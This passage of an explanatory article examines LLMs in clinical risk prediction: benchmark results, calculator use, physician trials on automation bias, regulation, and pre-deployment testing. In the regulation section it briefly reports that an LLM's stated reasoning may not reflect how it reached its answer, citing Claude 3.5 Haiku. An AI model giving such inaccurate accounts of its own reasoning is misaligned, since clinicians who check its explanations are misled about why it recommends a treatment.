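| Standardised case | A stated question and only the facts needed | 0.292–0.658 |
| Laboratory report | A full report with no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

The laboratory reports come closest to ordinary work, because the model has to notice what the problem is. One item concerns liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. A standard way to estimate the risk is the FIB-4 index:

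FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelet count × √ALT)

Suppose a 60-year-old patient has a platelet count of 180 and liver enzyme results of 60 for AST and 49 for ALT. The patient's FIB-4 index is 3,600 / 1,260, or about 2.9, which is above 2.67, a common cut-off for a high risk of advanced liver scarring. None of these results looks alarming on its own and nobody has asked for the index, so the model must detect that the report contains the values needed to calculate it.

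On these reports, the models averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant findings but only 0.392 for calculations. They scored 0.165 for matching the findings to published evidence, 0.366 for applying it and 0.160 for recommending what to do next. Across all items, they averaged 0.976 for safety and 0.236 for evidence-based decisions.

The safety score measures whether a response avoids particular errors, such as altering a result or misusing a threshold, so a vague answer that recommends nothing could score very well. The score for evidence-based decisions is low partly because a response had to name a source to earn the points for matching evidence. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a model could reach the right conclusion from the right rule and still lose those points. Most of the sources were Chinese, which may also have penalised models that relied on equivalent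 international guidelines.

Citations don't explain the low score for recommendations as easily, though a model that treats the prompt as a request for interpretation may stop before giving advice. Zhao and colleagues did not test doctors, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The doctors who graded a sample of responses agreed with each other least on whether a response had applied the evidence properly.

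The difference between the first row and the other two still holds. All ten systems answered questions about the guidelines almost perfectly, so a high score on a knowledge test is little evidence that a model will use the right guideline for a particular patient. When a doctor asks a specific question ("does this patient need a FIB-4, and what is it?"), the model doesn't have to identify the problem, as it would if the doctor pasted in a report and asked for comments.

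### Dividing the work

An LLM can take on more or less of a risk prediction, and each arrangement leaves a doctor with something different to check.

| The LLM's task | What a doctor can check | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk itself | Whether the figure is plausible | Badly calibrated numbers with a convincing explanation |
| Extract the facts for an established calculator | Each value against the record | A wrong value, or the wrong calculator |
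| Explain the output of a fitted model | The explanation against the model's actual weights | A plausible story about something the model did not do |

The second arrangement has the best evidence for tasks that already have a calculator. In the European tests of cardiovascular risk, agreement with cardiologists rose sharply once software did the calculation. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), Goodell and colleagues found that ChatGPT answered incorrectly in about a third of trials across 48 medical calculations. In their larger experiment, access to purpose-built calculators cut the error rate of GPT-based models from 64% to 4.8%, and that of Llama models from 88% to 16%. Current reasoning models would make fewer mistakes unaided, but a calculator costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same inputs.

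The remaining errors are less obvious. Laboratories report cholesterol in two units, and a normal value of 5.2 in one is about 200 in the other. If an LLM passes the number on without its unit, the calculated risk can be absurd even when the formula is correct. The LLM may also choose an equation that doesn't apply, such as one developed for people without heart disease when the patient has already had a heart attack. Software can catch many of these errors by rejecting impossible values and asking for the patient's history. A doctor can catch others if the screen shows each extracted value beside the sentence it came from.

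Direct estimates from a language model make more sense where no calculator exists or where the important facts are in free text. They also need correction against local outcomes. Such correction removed nearly all of the error in MedJev's inflated death risks. It fixes the average for each level of predicted risk, but it can't improve the ranking of patients by risk, and it won't help a patient whose decisive feature the model has missed.

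Explaining a fitted model is the least tested of the three arrangements. A language model that has not seen the fitted model's weights can only guess how that model reached a prediction, and in the study of deaths in intensive care its guesses were mostly wrong. Supplying the weights should help, but a weight in a prediction model does not measure the effect of a treatment. In one UK Biobank sample, for example, people who had heart attacks had slightly lower cholesterol than the rest. An LLM that turned this association into advice would wrongly tell patients that high cholesterol protects them.

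### Doctors and models together

Most proposals keep a doctor in charge of the final decision. That helps only if the doctor can tell when the model is wrong. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of diagnoses right, a model gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the model is right in 18, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. A doctor who always recognises the right answer when the two disagree would reach 98%. One who never changes their mind would stay at 80%, and one who always defers to the model would reach 90%, the same as the model alone.

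*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 therefore helped the doctors little, if at all, even though GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

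Doctors can also defer to a model's advice when they shouldn't. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them could consult an LLM's advice on six cases, but for half the group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of those cases. Average scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice. The physicians had all taken a course on using AI, so training did not fully protect them.

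The two trials are compatible, because doctors may ignore good advice that conflicts with their own opinion and accept bad advice when they have no firm opinion. If so, the quality of the model matters less than whether it gives doctors a usable sign of when to trust it. An LLM's fluency isn't a usable sign, and the stated confidence of the small model that predicted kidney injury wasn't either.

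The best-known field study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It covered almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. An LLM checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted the clinician only when it detected a possible problem. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The tool's design may explain some of this benefit, because clinicians formed their own opinion before they saw the model's output. However, patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. The tool also used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI staff helped run the study.

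Some doctors already choose to work in that order. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 German doctors who were training as general practitioners. Eight used AI daily and seven several times a week, mostly through free apps on their own devices. A typical trainee thought of some diagnoses first and then asked the model what was missing. One described taking inspiration from AI without letting it persuade them.

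Other answers suggest that this is harder than it sounds. Three of the 17 trainees said a model had nearly swayed them too far. Several thought general practitioners were especially at risk because they often have no colleague nearby to ask. The trainees checked answers against guidelines and their own knowledge, but one pointed out that noticing an error takes some existing knowledge. The doctors who most need the advice are therefore the least able to check it. Dreher and colleagues recorded what trainees believe about their own habits, and the trainees may be less careful in practice when they are busy.

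### What regulators ask

American law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information to support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and must not analyse images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions and relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation where only one is appropriate. The exemption does not cover chatbots that advise patients directly.

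The last condition is easy to apply to a calculator, because a doctor can read the formula and check the inputs. It is harder to apply to an LLM, whose written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition showed. A doctor can still check the recommendation itself by seeing whether the cited findings are in the record and whether the guideline supports the advice. For many decisions, that is enough. It works much less well for a bare risk of 27%, because a doctor can't tell by reading why the figure isn't 12%. Checking also takes time, which doctors don't have in an emergency.

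The European Union's AI Act places more responsibility on the developer and the hospital. High-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, will need human oversight, risk management, records of their operation and evidence of accuracy. Under the Act, the people who oversee a system should be aware that they may rely on it too much. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some uses, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The EU's medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

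Professional advice sorts tasks differently. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) divides intensive care tasks into three tiers by how much harm an error could do, whether it is reversible and how much judgement the doctor must supply. Drafting a discharge summary is in the lowest tier. Summarising a complicated patient for a ward round is in the middle tier, where the doctor must verify the output. Drug doses, triage and predictions of who will die are in the top tier, which the framework would confine to research and supervised pilots.

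By that standard, predicting death from hospital records should be among the last tasks a hospital hands over, even though it is the one at which untrained LLMs come closest to conventional models. The classification is the opinion of six specialists, and Devanand and colleagues say that nobody has tested it. Their literature search also ended in January 2025, before most of the stronger results appeared. But the tiers depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake are, and a better model doesn't make them less serious, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

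### Testing a model before use

A hospital can learn a lot about a model by running it on its own patients, without acting on the predictions, and comparing them with what happens. The patients should be consecutive, because selecting interesting cases or excluding incomplete records makes the test less like routine use. The hospital should also compare the model with its current method and with a simple model fitted to its own data.

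Checking calibration takes more patients than people tend to expect. To measure an event rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 860 patients at that level of predicted risk, and the same number in each group it wants to examine separately, such as women or people over 80. With those data, it can correct the predictions and count the missed cases and needless treatments at the threshold it plans to use.

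Running the model silently will miss rare failures, so the hospital should also test it on deliberately altered cases. Shuffling the facts, converting units correctly or adding an irrelevant remark about the weather should not change the answer, but removing the finding that supported the diagnosis should. Changing one risk factor at a time also tests the model's explanation. The hospital should run each case several times because the same prompt can produce different answers.

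After that, the hospital has to test the model with its staff. Some of the model's advice should be wrong, as in the Pakistani trial, to measure how often the hospital's own doctors notice and whether they do better when they record an opinion first. The hospital should run this test in a simulation so that the planted errors can't reach a patient.

These results apply only to the model version and prompt that were tested. If the developer replaces the model or someone rewrites the prompt, the hospital should repeat at least the calibration check and the altered cases. Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask whether it can keep a fixed version, and for how long.
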